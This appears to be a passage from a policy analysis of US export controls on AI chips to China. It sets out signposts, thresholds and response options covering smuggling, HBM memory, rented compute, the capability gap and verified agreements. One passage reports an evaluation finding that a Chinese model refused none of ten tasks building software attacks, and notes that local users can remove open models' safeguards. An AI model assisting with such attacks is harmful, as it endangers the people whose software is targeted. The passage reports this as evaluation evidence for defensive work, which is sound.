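| DUV servicing | Still unrestricted at the end of 2027, because the longest MATCH Act deadline would have passed in August | Tool limits | Tighten, in a bargain with the Dutch |
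| Trade gap | $10 billion a year across all transit countries, because that is about as much as all smuggling in 2025 | Chip controls | Tighten through audits and location checks |
| Rented chips | Over 1 million at the end of 2027, because renting would have failed to shrink under the November rule | Cloud oversight | Tighten by covering data centres in the United States |
| Capability gap | Under four months in two successive evaluations, because Chinese models have not come closer since 2023 | Strategies that rely on a lead | Seek a verified agreement, and move effort to defences that need no lead |
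| US licensing | Approval of B200-class chips before late 2028, when Huawei expects to have a comparable chip | Chip controls, strategies that rely on a lead | Move effort to measures that need no chokepoint |

The threshold for Huawei, 10% of Nvidia's output, is based on a rough calculation. Nvidia supplies about two thirds of the world's AI compute, so Huawei would supply nearly 7% at that level. Other Chinese designers made about half as many chips as Huawei in 2025, and at that ratio they would bring the Chinese total to about 10%. China's share from all sources, including smuggling and renting, is now just under 11%.

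A trade gap of $10 billion would represent 430,000 to 560,000 H100-equivalents at the prices implied by Epoch AI's figures. Epoch AI's median estimate for all smuggling in 2025, 480,000, falls within that range. The gap may already have passed the $10 billion threshold, since SemiAnalysis expects Chinese server imports from Malaysia and Indonesia to reach about $11 billion in 2026. But that figure includes any servers that those countries recorded as exports to China, which would not add to the gap.

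Shipments into Malaysia would be a worse signpost than the mismatch in shipments out of it. Taiwan's computer exports to Malaysia reached $1.87 billion in March 2025, up 366% in a year, Tom's Hardware reported. Smuggling could explain the rise, but so could Malaysia's data-centre boom or a rush to buy before the Diffusion Rule took effect.

The threshold for the capability gap requires two low readings in a row to reduce false alarms. Suppose the true gap is seven months and single evaluations scatter around it with a standard deviation of two months. About one reading in 15 would then fall below four months by chance, so a year with ten evaluations would have an even chance of at least one false alarm. Requiring two in a row cuts that chance to about 4%, if the errors are independent.

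Officials also need to choose one measure of the lead in advance, because an official who could pick a figure afterwards could defend almost any policy. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) rated that Chinese model equal overall to an American model six months older, but equal at hacking to one only four months older. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 465*, reported a similar result from Britain's AI Security Institute, with a somewhat longer gap on hacking exercises that take many steps. Epoch AI estimates that the best open-weight models have been four months behind the best closed ones since January 2026, while its average lag for Chinese models since 2023 is seven months.

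### Whether the warning comes soon enough

To decide whether an action can wait, Dewar and colleagues ask how soon the assumption could fail, how well anyone could foresee the failure, and how long the action takes. Waiting is safe if the warning would leave enough time to complete the action, or if the action would still help after the failure.

The high-bandwidth memory (HBM) signpost gives too little warning if officials set the trigger at the level they fear. CXMT's wafer numbers give about five months' notice of finished chips. The MATCH Act would give allies 150 days to adopt matching controls, and yields would begin to fall only 12 to 18 months after servicing stopped. Tightening would therefore take at least 17 months to have much effect, a year longer than the notice. SemiAnalysis expects CXMT's HBM wafers to nearly double each year, from 55,000 a month at the end of 2027 to 100,000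 at the end of 2028. To gain the extra year, officials would need to set the trigger at about half the level they fear. If that level is 100,000 wafers a month, the trigger should be about 55,000.

The president can announce a change in US licensing at any time, so it may come without warning. Officials should still count deliveries rather than announcements. Jensen Huang said at a trade show in March that Nvidia was restarting H200 production for Chinese customers (Gerut, 2026, *Encrypted texts reveal how Nvidia chips and U.S. tech are being smuggled*), but China had still received none in April.

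The theft of a leading model would also come without warning, and no one could recover the copy afterwards. American developers therefore have to protect their models without waiting for a signpost.

### Poorly observed quantities and interested parties

Smuggling is the hardest of the eight to observe. C4ADS (2026), a Washington research group that investigates illicit networks, searched six months of government records and counted only chips that documents or trade data named explicitly. It concluded its findings "almost certainly understate the true volume of diverted chips". A low count may therefore mean only that smugglers kept chips out of the records.

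Unreleased models are nearly as difficult to measure. CAISI tested GLM-5.2 by downloading its weights and running them on its own servers, which is possible only after a developer publishes them. If Chinese companies stop releasing weights, CAISI will have to test their models through the companies' own services, where it cannot check what is running.

Testers who follow only the best-known Chinese companies could also miss the next model like R1. Gul observes that hardly anyone had heard of DeepSeek before R1, and that China has dozens of capable developers while America has three leaders. The signpost should therefore track the best model from any Chinese developer.

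Most of the figures come from organisations with a stake in them. Z.ai, which developed GLM-5.2, rated the model's coding ability between that of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, but CAISI found it significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6 on its own private software test. An interested source's figure can still be close to an independent one. China Daily reported a gap of about 3% in test scores, and Stanford had found a gap of 2.7% in March.

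CAISI is not neutral either, so its reports are most persuasive when they show the American lead shrinking, as they did between April and July 2026. Similarly, Huawei's admission that a component shortage had raised its prices is better evidence of scarcity than an American official's statement would be. Ahmed reported in November that the American lead could now widen again.

### Choosing a response

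Tightening a control makes sense while it still withholds something China cannot replace. The HBM, servicing, smuggling and renting signposts all track leaks in such controls. Buyers who lose one source turn to the others, so officials who tighten one control should also watch the related signposts. They also have to allow for retaliation, such as the rare-earth export restrictions China imposed in 2025.

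Trading a control away works best well before the control loses its effect. Chinese officials asked for relief from the HBM controls in 2025, so Washington could get something in return for easing them now. As CXMT expands, China will have less reason to make concessions for foreign memory.

The objection to selling early is that it makes the failure happen sooner, because memory sold in 2027 would go into AI chips that run for years, and Washington could not recall it. In a safer trade, both sides' concessions would last equally long, as they did in the one-year suspensions of 2025. Annual quotas would also let Washington stop selling if China broke the deal.

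A verified agreement depends less on who makes the chips. Satellite images like those Epoch AI used to estimate the size of Huawei's data centre in Inner Mongolia would work equally well for a site full of smuggled Nvidia chips. The top of that estimate was about four times the bottom. That range is too wide to enforce a precise cap, but the method would reveal a site as large as the biggest in America. Inspectors could narrow the range if China admitted them.

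Timing is the main difficulty with an agreement. China is unlikely to accept a freeze that leaves it far behind, and the United States will have less to offer once its lead has gone. The capability signpost is triggered when the lead falls to four months. Negotiations would probably take longer than that, so American officials should open them while the lead is still six to eight months.

Some useful measures do not depend on chokepoints. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 did not refuse any of ten tasks that involved building attacks on software, and anyone who runs an open model on their own computers can remove its safeguards. Defenders can still test each new model quickly and fix the flaws it can find. Just Security reports that the United States and nine other governments already share methods for evaluating models, and two of them published results from their joint test of Kimi K3 within days.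 These measures require money and expert staff, and they do not slow Chinese developers. But they are worth having even if every chokepoint holds, so governments have no reason to wait for a signpost to start them.
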